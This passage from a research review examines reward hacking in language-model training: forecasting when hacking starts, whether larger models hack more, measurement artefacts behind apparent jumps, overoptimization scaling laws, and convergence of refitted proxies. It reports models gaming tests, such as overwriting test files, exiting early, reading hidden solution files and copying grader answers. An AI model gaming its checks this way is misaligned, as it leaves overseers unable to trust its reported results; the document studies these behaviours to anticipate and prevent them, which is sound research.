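where S(t) is the table of probabilities at step t and B is the batch of outcomes just drawn. The factor α strengthens or weakens tendencies that a problem already has, and the term β adds new ones, such as a tendency to hack that spreads from other problems. The full version applies the update to log-odds and weights each outcome by its reward relative to its group, as GRPO does. The researchers fit α and β to the behavior they recorded in real runs.

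For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model and forecast eight training recipes for the larger one. The recipes differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. Each recipe also had ten real runs, which the simulator never used. For comparison, they used five of the real runs to forecast the other five.

| Forecast based on | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
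|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Chance affects this comparison as much as the simulator does. The median onset differed by almost a quarter between two sets of five runs with identical settings, so a single training run is weak evidence of when hacking will start. SimHack averages over 100 simulated runs, which avoids most of this noise.

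Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which used the lowest learning rate of the eight. Its runs probably never reached a hack rate of one half, and the study counts the last step as the onset when that happens. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

The researchers then used SimHack to choose the order of training problems. They compared four ordinary orderings with four they had designed and the simulator favored. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6 percent later on average with the favored orderings, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before that point. An ordering that put easy problems first led to hacking sooner than many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the hard problems are left for the end, when correct programs become rare and compete little with hacks.

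Using more rollouts per problem also made onset come earlier, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. A higher starting hack rate did not reliably lead to earlier onset. In one comparison, the policy that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark.

This is compatible with exposure's success as a predictor. Lyu and colleagues compared exploits that competed under almost identical training settings, while Deng and colleagues compared different policies and recipes. A head start helps an exploit against other exploits in the same run, but it may not make up for a lower learning rate or stronger competition from honest solutions.

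The forecasts take less computing time than real training only when designers compare many recipes. The ten small reference runs took about as much computing time as three runs of the larger model. The researchers also measured the starting probabilities from 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 problems. Nearly 4,000 ordinary training steps would use as many rollouts, though designers need to collect these only once for each starting model.

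### Asking the model about its tests

Exposure and SimHack both use information from before training. Beigi and colleagues looked for signs during training that hacking was approaching. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems, rewarding it for the share of tests it passed. The test suite was incomplete and open to three exploits: an object that counts as equal to anything, an early exit from the program, and a file that changes how the testing software runs. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80 percent of these flawed tests but less than 10 percent of a complete test suite, which they used only for measurement.

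At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model the same set of finished programs. They asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and, if it could pass without solving the problem, how. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5.

| Training step | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 | Assessments of correctness reach the onset threshold |
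| 47 | Predictions of what the tests will accept reach it |
| About 100 | Pass rate on the complete tests peaks at 0.49 |
| 103 | Explanations of how an exploit works reach the threshold |
| 164 | Hack rate is at least 25 percent at two evaluations in a row |
| End of training | Pass rate is 0.86 on the flawed tests and 0.12 on the complete ones |

The model could explain the exploits about 60 steps before it used them regularly. About a third of the exploits it could explain when asked did not appear in its written reasoning during training.

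The researchers combined the three scores into one warning signal: the share of a fixed set of known hacks for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions. Among checkpoints (saved copies of the model) with a hack rate below 5 percent, the average hack rate 20 steps later was 5 percent when the signal was low, 18 percent when it was intermediate and 37 percent when it was high. Among checkpoints with a low signal that were already hacking in 15 to 30 percent of rollouts, the average hack rate 20 steps later was 25 percent. A model that rarely hacked but had a high signal could therefore be closer to widespread hacking than one that already hacked more often but had a low signal.

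The length of the warning depends on the thresholds the researchers chose. The signal passed 0.35 at about step 124, 40 steps before onset, defined as a hack rate of 25 percent. Defining onset as a lower rate, such as 5 percent, would shorten the lead. The judging models also had no access to test results, so they scored answers on clarity and specificity rather than accuracy. A confident but wrong prediction could score well, so a rising score does not by itself show that the model understood the tests better.

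The pass rate on the complete tests stopped improving near step 100, about 60 steps before the official onset at step 164. Between those steps, a growing share of programs passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete ones, and these did not count as hacks. Part of the apparently sudden onset is therefore a gradual decline that the definition of a hack excludes. Designers who had only the flawed tests would have missed this warning, because the pass rate on those tests kept rising.

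To check whether the signal reflected something that contributes to hacking, the researchers removed the patterns of internal activity associated with high scores. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding tasks barely changed. The model also failed the flawed tests more often, so the patterns seem to be involved in passing tests generally, whether honestly or not.

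### Forecasts and unknown exploits

Pan and colleagues argued that past performance trends give little warning of a phase transition. The newer results weaken this claim because other measurements can give a warning. They also go further than the anomaly detectors in Pan and colleagues' benchmark, which examine policies only after training. But all of these forecasts concern exploits the researchers already knew about.

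Exposure requires a list of exploits and the judge's acceptance rate for each. SimHack requires earlier runs in which hacking occurred and a detector that labels hacks. Beigi and colleagues calculated their warning signal from examples of successful hacks, which they could identify only with the complete tests. They acknowledge that a fixed set of known exploits may not represent the variety of hacking in practice.

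Deng and colleagues argue that complex training environments can make hacking easier to detect than to prevent. A designer who knows about an exploit may therefore be unable to remove it easily, but a forecast would let them choose a safer training recipe or stop training before hacking starts.

Sampling from the model before training offers limited protection against unknown exploits. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 responses from each starting model to measure how often it used each exploit. A sample of that size has only a one in three chance of containing an exploit that the model uses once in 10,000 responses. A training run of 300 steps with 256 responses at each step would contain it about eight times, even if its rate never grew. Even when the sample does contain the exploit, a person reading it must still recognize it as one.

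General conditions give a weaker warning that does not depend on a list. When the pass rate is low and has stopped improving, any exploit has little competition. Designers can watch for this, but they cannot tell from it which behavior will take over or when. If the pass rate recovers, it might be because the model has begun to hack.

Model size also makes onset harder to predict. Pan and colleagues found thresholds in network size, while most of these forecasts concern training time for a single model. SimHack did carry over from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 4 billion, but both could already rewrite the tests. If only the larger model could carry out an exploit, the smaller model's runs would contain no examples to show how that exploit grows. This is a realistic concern, since the smallest model that Beigi and colleagues trained hardly hacked at all.

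Hacking can also begin after training, when none of these forecasts apply. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three trained models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of the earlier games and access to a hidden copy of the solution. They often played several games before first using the hidden solution, and after that they almost always used it again.

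## Evidence from language models, and the case for smooth change

The thresholds Pan and colleagues reported came from small networks in simulators. For language models, the evidence for a size threshold comes from a handful of models, and findings conflict on whether larger models hack more at all. Experiments with learned reward models have mostly produced smooth curves. Researchers have also long debated whether sudden gains in language models' abilities are real or result from how those abilities are measured, and the same doubts apply to sudden hacking.

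### Larger models do not always hack more

Beigi and colleagues trained coding models of several sizes on the same flawed tests. At the end of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked in 8 percent of its rollouts, the 7-billion model in 48 percent and the 14-billion model in 65 percent. They call this pattern "threshold-like". They also list a 32-billion-parameter model in their setup, but give no hack rate for it in the size comparison.

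Three data points are too few to show a threshold, and these lie close to a straight line when parameter count is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The hack rate rose by 40 percentage points between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, a span of 2.2 doublings, or 18 points per doubling. It rose by another 17 points in the next doubling, from 7 to 14 billion. A jump at 4 billion followed by a slow rise would fit just as well, because the comparison includes no model between 1.5 and 7 billion.

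These models may differ in more than size. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on questions about exploits matches the base version's, not the instruction-tuned version's, while the 14-billion-parameter model in the main experiment was instruction-tuned. All the models also had the same training budget, so the smallest might have started hacking in a longer run.

Other studies found no increase in reward hacking with model size. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions.

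A weak language model judged each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of reference models checked its judgments. At the first checkpoint, the panel rejected about 39 percent of the criteria that the judge newly credited. That share rose by about 25 percentage points during training at all three sizes. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, but even the lowest rate was 11.9 percent, for a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward.

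In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) also found less hacking in stronger models. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, which check each feature separately, but not the hidden tests, which check the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in a single query. The researchers measured hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. This gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

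The gap is a doubtful measure of hacking, though. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap nearly equals the share of hidden tests that the program failed. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but gets the combinations wrong can have the same gap as one that memorizes the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues did find deliberate cheating, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs in a table. But the gap, their main measure, does not separate such cases from poor engineering, which is naturally more common in weaker models.

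### Ability and inclination

A model's hack rate depends on how often it finds a working exploit and how often it uses the exploits it finds. Suppose a weak model finds an exploit in 20 percent of its attempts and uses it half of the time, while a strong model finds one in 80 percent and uses it a tenth of the time. Their hack rates are 10 and 8 percent. The strong model finds exploits four times as often, but comparing only the hack rates would suggest that ability makes little difference.

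Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks that have honest solutions but also offer shortcuts. In one task, the agent must search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers. OpenAI's o3 instead found an index file that belonged to the grading system and copied the answers from it. Each task also has a hard version, which requires more honest work but offers the same shortcuts. Five of the models show how loosely success and hacking are related:

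| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 took shortcuts on the standard versions. (A run can count as both solved and hacked, so the success rates are not a pure measure of honest ability.)

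The two DeepSeek models make the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture, a size of 671 billion parameters and their pretraining data. DeepSeek trained V3 further mainly on example answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times V3's and was higher in all four families of tasks, a difference that size cannot explain. Thaman treats the result as strong evidence that exploits are associated with reinforcement learning, but not as proof that reinforcement learning causes them, because the models' post-training also differed in other ways.

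Beigi and colleagues found a similar separation in a smaller model. After training on the flawed tests, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B explained exploits better than any of their other models, but it hacked in only 48 percent of rollouts, less often than the other instruction-tuned models of about its size. They suggest that its earlier safety training partly suppressed the hacking.

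In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the twelve models' average hack rates correlated only weakly with their win rates in games without hacking. The correlation is about 0.3, and it falls below 0.1 without Gemma 4 31B, which had by far the lowest win rate. Individual models also did not hack consistently. Grok 4.1 Fast read a hidden solution in 56 percent of its trajectories but never edited its opponent's prompt. In a separate experiment, instructions to follow the rules lowered the hack rates of all five models tested, and an explicit ban on hacking lowered them further, though presumably neither changed the models' abilities.

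Comparisons between finished models from different companies can't locate a capability threshold for reward hacking. If a new model hacks much more than its predecessor, the cause may be greater skill at finding exploits, a different training method or even a different prompt.

### Two jumps that depend on the task

Two of these benchmarks did show abrupt changes, but as the task varied rather than the model. Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, with each step depending on the results of the previous ones. The exploit rate rose moderately up to a length of four, sharply at five, and then leveled off.

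Thaman traces the jump to the structure of the tasks. In the first four steps, agents can check their own work, for example by counting rows. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. An agent that cannot confirm that an honest answer is right may find a shortcut more attractive. Because the task changes abruptly at this step, a model whose behavior responds smoothly to its circumstances could still produce the jump.

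The data behind it are also sparse. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so a single exploit moves its rate by 20 percentage points. Across all 13 models, the average rate at length five was 8.1 percent, or about five of 65 chains. Thaman reports that the jump appeared in all four families of tasks, but so few exploits can hardly establish that. The difference between standard and hard tasks is better supported, since none of the 13 models hacked less on the hard ones. Thaman calls this a "complexity threshold", but comparing two levels of difficulty can't distinguish a threshold from a steady increase.

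*Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports an even sharper change. Five models played Wordle on a computer that contained a file with the solution, hidden at one of six levels of difficulty. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every trajectory at the easiest level and in none at the five harder ones. The other three models' hack rates declined gradually as the file became harder to find.

At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the solution was. At the next level, the file was still in the agent's home folder, but the agent had to list the folder's contents to find it. The two models used an answer when the prompt pointed it out, but apparently didn't search for one. They may have treated the directions as permission. Also, with 30 trajectories at each level, observing zero hacks is consistent with a true hack rate of up to about 10 percent.

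This is a discovery in the earlier sense, since an exploit that a model never finds cannot compete with honest play. However, the experimenters varied how easy the exploit was to find while using the same models. To show a threshold in capability, they would have to keep the file in one place and vary the model's skill at searching.

### Smooth decline with learned reward models

The best-known evidence for gradual change comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). It dates from before developers commonly trained language models on programming tests that the models could tamper with. The researchers used GPT-3 models that wrote single answers to prompts. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller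 reward models on these labels as proxies.

They optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure the amount of optimization, they used the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward closely followed

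R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly its errors catch up. Under the best-of-n formula the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Number of samples n | KL divergence | d | True reward |
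|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0.00 |

The reward declines slowly after its peak, falling by a quarter only when a designer draws about 150 times as many samples as at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

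Reinforcement learning also produced a gradual rise and fall. The KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and a graph against training time instead of d would have much the same shape. The coefficients also changed smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger.

Gao and colleagues found that policy size, the variable behind the transitions that Pan and colleagues found, made little difference to overoptimization. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from training, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. Two sizes are too few to rule out a threshold at some other size,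 and even three are too few to establish one.

The study did find one threshold, in the amount of training data. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved with more data above that number.

Later studies mostly extended the formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit the results of these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features, such as answer length.

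Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, the allowed divergence or the logarithm of the data, limits the gain. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 21 percent. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward, a law of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

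The formula has a bend where the two limits are equal, but no jump. It implies that a policy's distance from its starting point should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Optimizing beyond that risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

These smooth results are compatible with sudden hacking in other settings. A learned reward model makes many small errors across many kinds of prompts, and an average over those prompts can fall gradually even if the language model's behavior on some of them changes abruptly. By contrast, an overwritable test file has one large flaw that the model can exploit on every problem. The smooth curves are therefore good evidence about proxies with many small errors, but weaker evidence about programming tests.

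### A turning point is not a jump

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied methods that choose among a fixed model's answers, including best-of-n and *best-of-Poisson*, a variant in which the number of samples is random. They tried to prove a theorem that the expected true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases. It could then improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall (hacking), or fall and then rise, which they call "reward grokking".

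For best-of-n, let u be an answer's position when all the model's answers are ranked by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The highest position among n random answers has probability density n × u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. The expected true reward is the average true reward under this density.

The theorem as stated is too general, because it covers every bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose that the bottom half of the answers are useless, those from the 50th to the 90th percentile are good, those from the 90th to the 99.9th are exploits that the proxy overrates, and the top 0.1 percent are excellent. Let good and excellent answers have a true reward of 1 and all others 0. The expected true reward is then

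0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n.

The curve rises from 0.40 for one sample to 0.61 for three, falls to 0.05 for 45, and rises again to 0.99 for 5,000. The proof is wrong because it applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

A narrower version does hold for best-of-n. If the true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as n increases. This covers the usual picture of hacking, in which a higher proxy score indicates a better answer up to a point and a worse one beyond it. The distinction matters in practice because Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm that finds the best n by looking for the one point where the slope is zero. With two turning points, it could settle on the worst n.

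Even where the theorem holds, it is about the number of turns, not their sharpness. At a turning point the slope changes sign, but the true reward stays continuous. A simple case shows how steep the fall can be for best-of-n. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is an exploit with the highest proxy score and a true reward of 0, and all other answers have a true reward of 1. The expected true reward is the chance that none of the n answers is an exploit, or 0.999^n. It falls to 90 percent at about 105 samples and to 10 percent at about 2,300, which is 22 times as many. If the exploit is rarer, the fall happens at larger n, but this factor stays nearly the same.

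A designer who tests only at 100 and 10,000 samples would see the true reward fall from 90 percent to almost nothing. The drop would look sudden, although the underlying curve is smooth.

These limits don't apply to reinforcement learning, which changes the model and can produce a much steeper fall through the feedback between sampling and reward. Best-of-n always samples from the same model, so its answers never become more skillful.

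### All-or-nothing measures

The debate about measurement began with *emergent abilities*, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as capabilities that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly once size or computing power passes a threshold. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how performance was measured. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes their case: a model's probability of reasoning correctly can improve smoothly while an all-or-nothing score shows a sudden leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth.

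For example, suppose a hack needs ten steps, such as finding the test file, working out its format and replacing it without causing an error. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, the whole hack succeeds with probability s^10.

| Success rate per step | Success rate of the whole exploit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

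As the success rate per step rises from 80 to 95 percent, the exploit goes from failing about nine times in ten to working more than half the time. If a study included only a model at 70 percent and one at 95 percent, hacking would seem to appear suddenly. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes the same point about any measure of the form x^n that researchers sample at only a few points.

Steps are rarely independent in practice, and agents can often try again. If an agent can retry each failed step once, an 80 percent success rate per step becomes 96 percent, and a ten-step exploit succeeds 66 percent of the time instead of 11 percent. An agent that becomes slightly more persistent can therefore appear to have become much more capable.

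An agent that overwrites someone's tests does the same harm even if its success at each step improved gradually. Training also depends on the all-or-nothing outcome, since the model earns the reward only when the whole exploit works. Raising the success rate at each step from 50 to 80 percent makes the whole exploit succeed about 110 times as often. Under the growth law for plain policy gradient, this would shorten the wait before takeover by a similar factor, perhaps from far beyond the end of a run to well within it. The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues matters mainly for prediction, because designers who measure the individual steps may see the danger coming.

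Other researchers dispute that continuous measures remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on multiple-choice exams in three ways: accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. On all three, models stayed near the level of guessing until their *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain value, and then improved. This is evidence of a real tipping point, but one where performance starts to improve without jumping.

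*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script, where discontinuities remain under continuous measures. It also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as emergent. Their score divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighboring models. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the total change is 85 points and the typical change is 10, which gives 8.5. That is below their cutoff, even though the last model scores far higher than the rest.

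*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. It notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had accepted that some discontinuities could be real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the dispute is partly about meaning, because a continuous score may improve without the model having mastered the task. Similarly, a model that completes nine of the ten steps in a hack has not yet carried out the hack.

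The cutoffs that Beigi and colleagues used to define a hack could have a similar effect. If a model's programs go from passing 12 percent of the complete tests to passing 8 percent, they fall below the 10 percent limit, and the hack rate can jump even though the programs are barely worse. The pass rates at each model size would show whether this contributed to the difference between the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

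### Axes, gaps between models and averages

The scale of the horizontal axis can also make a steady increase look like a threshold. Suppose the hack rate rises by 1 percentage point per billion parameters, so that models with 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters hack in 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 percent of rollouts. These points form a straight line on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis the curve looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply.

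Changing the scale of an axis can change how steep a curve looks, but it cannot remove a true discontinuity. Calling a curve steep is therefore not very informative without naming the axis. Developers usually care about the next model they plan to train. If each new model is ten times the size of the last, a rise from 10 to 100 percent from one model to the next is sudden for that developer, even if models of intermediate sizes would show a smooth curve.

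Averages can have the opposite effect and hide real jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to do addition and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. Models that differed only in their random seed split into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. To check whether an all-or-nothing score had caused the split, the researchers switched to a continuous measure, the largest error on any single token of the answer, and still found two groups.

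If hacking behaves this way, a smooth average could consist entirely of extreme cases. Suppose that every run ends with a hack rate of either 0 or 90 percent, and that the share of runs that hack rises steadily with model size:

| Relative model size | Share of runs that hack | Mean hack rate | Median hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 45% | no single value |
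| 8 | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 16 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

Across the same runs, the mean rises gradually while the median jumps. A single run at each size could be misleading, as with the traffic agents that Laidlaw and colleagues trained near the critical penalty strength.

The mean and the median are both correct here. The probability of hacking changes smoothly with model size, but the outcome of any one run is all or nothing. A developer who trains a single large model gets only one outcome, so the smooth average is little reassurance.

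### What a convincing demonstration would need

A study could test for a threshold by training several models with sizes between the two where the hack rate seems to jump, for example by 40 points. If the change is smooth, the largest difference in hack rate between neighboring models will shrink as the sizes get closer together, but if there is a real jump, one difference will stay large no matter how close the sizes are. For the models of Beigi and colleagues, this would mean adding sizes such as 2, 3, 4 and 5 billion parameters.

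The models would need the same pretraining data and the same post-training, which rules out most comparisons between commercial products. They would also need enough training for the hack rate to level off at every size. Otherwise, a steady shift in onset time across model sizes could be mistaken for a size threshold.

Each size would need many runs. If half of all runs at some size end in hacking, three runs will all end the same way a quarter of the time, giving a false impression of consistency. Ten runs will do so only about once in 500 cases. Researchers should plot every run alongside the average, so that a split into two groups is visible.

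Besides the hack rate, the researchers would have to measure the success rate at each step of an exploit, or the average true reward, to see whether a cutoff had created the jump. To separate ability from inclination, they could ask each model outright to cheat and record how often it succeeds. A sudden rise in that success rate would suggest discovery. If models of every size could cheat well when asked, but only those above a certain size did so unprompted, the cause would more likely be a crossing or a change in inclination.

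None of the comparisons between language models described here meets all these conditions. A comparison that did would still not test the effect of refitting. To test that, researchers would have to change the proxy in smaller and smaller steps and check whether the largest change in behavior also shrinks.

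## What convergence proofs assume, and which jumps break them

The best-known convergence result for refitting is a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues about predictive models that change the data used to retrain them. It gives an exact condition for convergence, so we can use it to tell which sudden changes in behavior threaten convergence.

### The theorem

Let θ be the parameters of a deployed model. The *distribution map* D takes θ to D(θ), the distribution of the data that appear once the model is in use. For a bank, θ is a scoring rule and D(θ) describes the applicants and their defaults under that rule. The bank refits by finding the parameters G(θ) with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ). A stable point is a θ for which G(θ) = θ.

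The theorem has three assumptions:

- **Sensitivity.** For any two models, W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖. Here W₁ is the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the data record only whether a rollout contains an exploit, as 1 or 0, then W₁ is the difference between the two hack rates.
- **Strong convexity.** As θ moves away from the best fit, the slope of the loss grows by at least γ per unit of distance.
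- **Smoothness.** The slope of the loss changes by at most β when a data point, or θ itself, moves by one unit.

It follows that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) × ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, and each refit brings any two models closer together. There is then exactly one stable point, and refitting converges to it from any start.

In outline, the proof starts at the best fit G(θ), where the average loss on the data D(θ) has slope zero (ignoring the edges of the parameter space). Replacing these data with D(θ′) moves them by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ on average, so the slope at G(θ) changes by at most β times that amount. At the new best fit the slope is zero again. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the new best fit is at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖/γ away from the old one.

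With squared error, (z − θ)², β and γ both equal 2 and the best fit is the average of the data. The condition is then ε < 1. If ε is 0.5, seven refits reduce the distance from the stable point to less than 1 percent of its original size.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that refitting can fail if any of the assumptions is dropped. Suppose the loss is zθ, a straight line in θ, where θ must lie between −1 and 1 and deploying θ produces data z = εθ. A straight line has its minimum at one end of the range, so the refitted model alternates between −1 and 1 however small ε is. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, constructed a case that meets the assumptions and converges no faster than the factor εβ/γ allows, so no proof from these assumptions alone can guarantee faster convergence.

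### Proxies and optimizers in the theorem's terms

In reward hacking, an optimizer responds to the proxy the way people respond to a deployed model.

| In the theorem | When designers refit a proxy |
|---|---|
| Model parameters θ | Parameters of the proxy, such as the weights of a reward model |
| Data D(θ) | Labeled rollouts from a policy trained against the proxy |
| Refitting | Fitting the proxy again on those rollouts |
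| Stable point | A proxy that does not change when refitted on the behavior it provokes |

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) divides such problems into learning about the distribution map and then optimizing. For a proxy reward, learning about the map takes a lot of compute because each observation requires a complete training run.

The match is imperfect in two ways. First, a neural reward model's loss is not strongly convex in the network's weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by working with the model's predictions instead. Squared error is strongly convex in the predictions, even if the network is complicated. But this approach requires a stricter measure of how much the data change, the χ² divergence, which divides each squared change in probability by the original probability.

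That division makes the measure very sensitive to behavior that used to be rare. A rise in the hack rate from 40 to 50 percent gives a χ² divergence of 0.04, while a rise from 0.1 to 50 percent gives about 249. With squared error and predictions that can range from 0 to 1, the convergence condition can hold only if the divergence between the data from any two proxies is below 1. No revision of the proxy could then raise a hack rate of 0.1 percent above about 3.3 percent. The theorem covers neural networks, but its condition excludes the sudden spread of a rare exploit.

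The second mismatch concerns the map from models to data. Perdomo and colleagues require it to be fixed, so that deploying the same model at two different times leads to the same distribution of data. Reinforcement learning meets this requirement only on average over many runs, and a designer usually sees just one. Hacking can start at different times in two runs against the same proxy, or may never start in one of them.

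### A penalty for one exploit

A small model shows how refitting can fail. Let θ ∈ [0, 1] be the penalty for using a particular exploit. After each training run, the designers set θ to the observed hack rate, which is the best fit under squared error. Without a penalty, the exploit earns half a point more than honest work, so a perfect optimizer exploits when θ is below 1/2 and works honestly otherwise.

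If the optimizer cannot carry out the exploit, the hack rate is zero whatever the penalty θ, so one refit sets θ to 0 and it stays there. If the optimizer can carry out the exploit, a penalty of 0 leads to a hack rate of 100 percent, so the designers raise θ to 1. The hacking stops, the next refit returns θ to 0, and the hacking resumes. Perdomo and colleagues use the same alternating sequence as an example of a problem without a stable point.

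Real policies are less decisive. Suppose instead that the hack rate follows a logistic curve with steepness k,

p(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(θ − 1/2))).

Its steepest slope, at θ = 1/2, has magnitude k/4, so ε = k/4 and the theorem guarantees convergence for k below 4. The table shows successive penalties, starting from 0.60.

| Refit | k = 2 (ε = 0.5) | k = 8 (ε = 2) | Abrupt switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
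| 1 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1 |

At k = 8 the response is continuous and there is a stable point at 1/2, but refitting moves away from it and ends up alternating between about 0.02 and 0.98. The absence of jumps therefore doesn't guarantee convergence; the response must also be shallow enough.

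This condition is strict in this model. At k = 4, the policy still exploits in 12 percent of rollouts under the full penalty of 1, and works honestly in 12 percent when there is no penalty. The guarantee does not cover any policy that responds more sharply to the penalty than this.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee a low hack rate. When refitting settles, the penalty is 1/2 and the hack rate is 50 percent. The refits make the penalty an accurate prediction of the hack rate, but they aren't designed to lower that rate. Perdomo and colleagues proved that when ε is small, every stable point is close to the model with the lowest loss on the data it brings about, but "loss" here means prediction error, not the hack rate.

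The assumption that θ falls once the hacking stops is more plausible for a learned reward model than for a penalty someone sets by hand. No sensible designer would remove a penalty because it worked, and if θ were never lowered, a single refit would raise it to 1 and end the hacking for good. But when a reward model is fitted only to the latest rollouts, its data contain no examples of the exploit once the policy has stopped using it, so nothing in the data keeps the exploit's score low.

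### Jumps as the proxy changes

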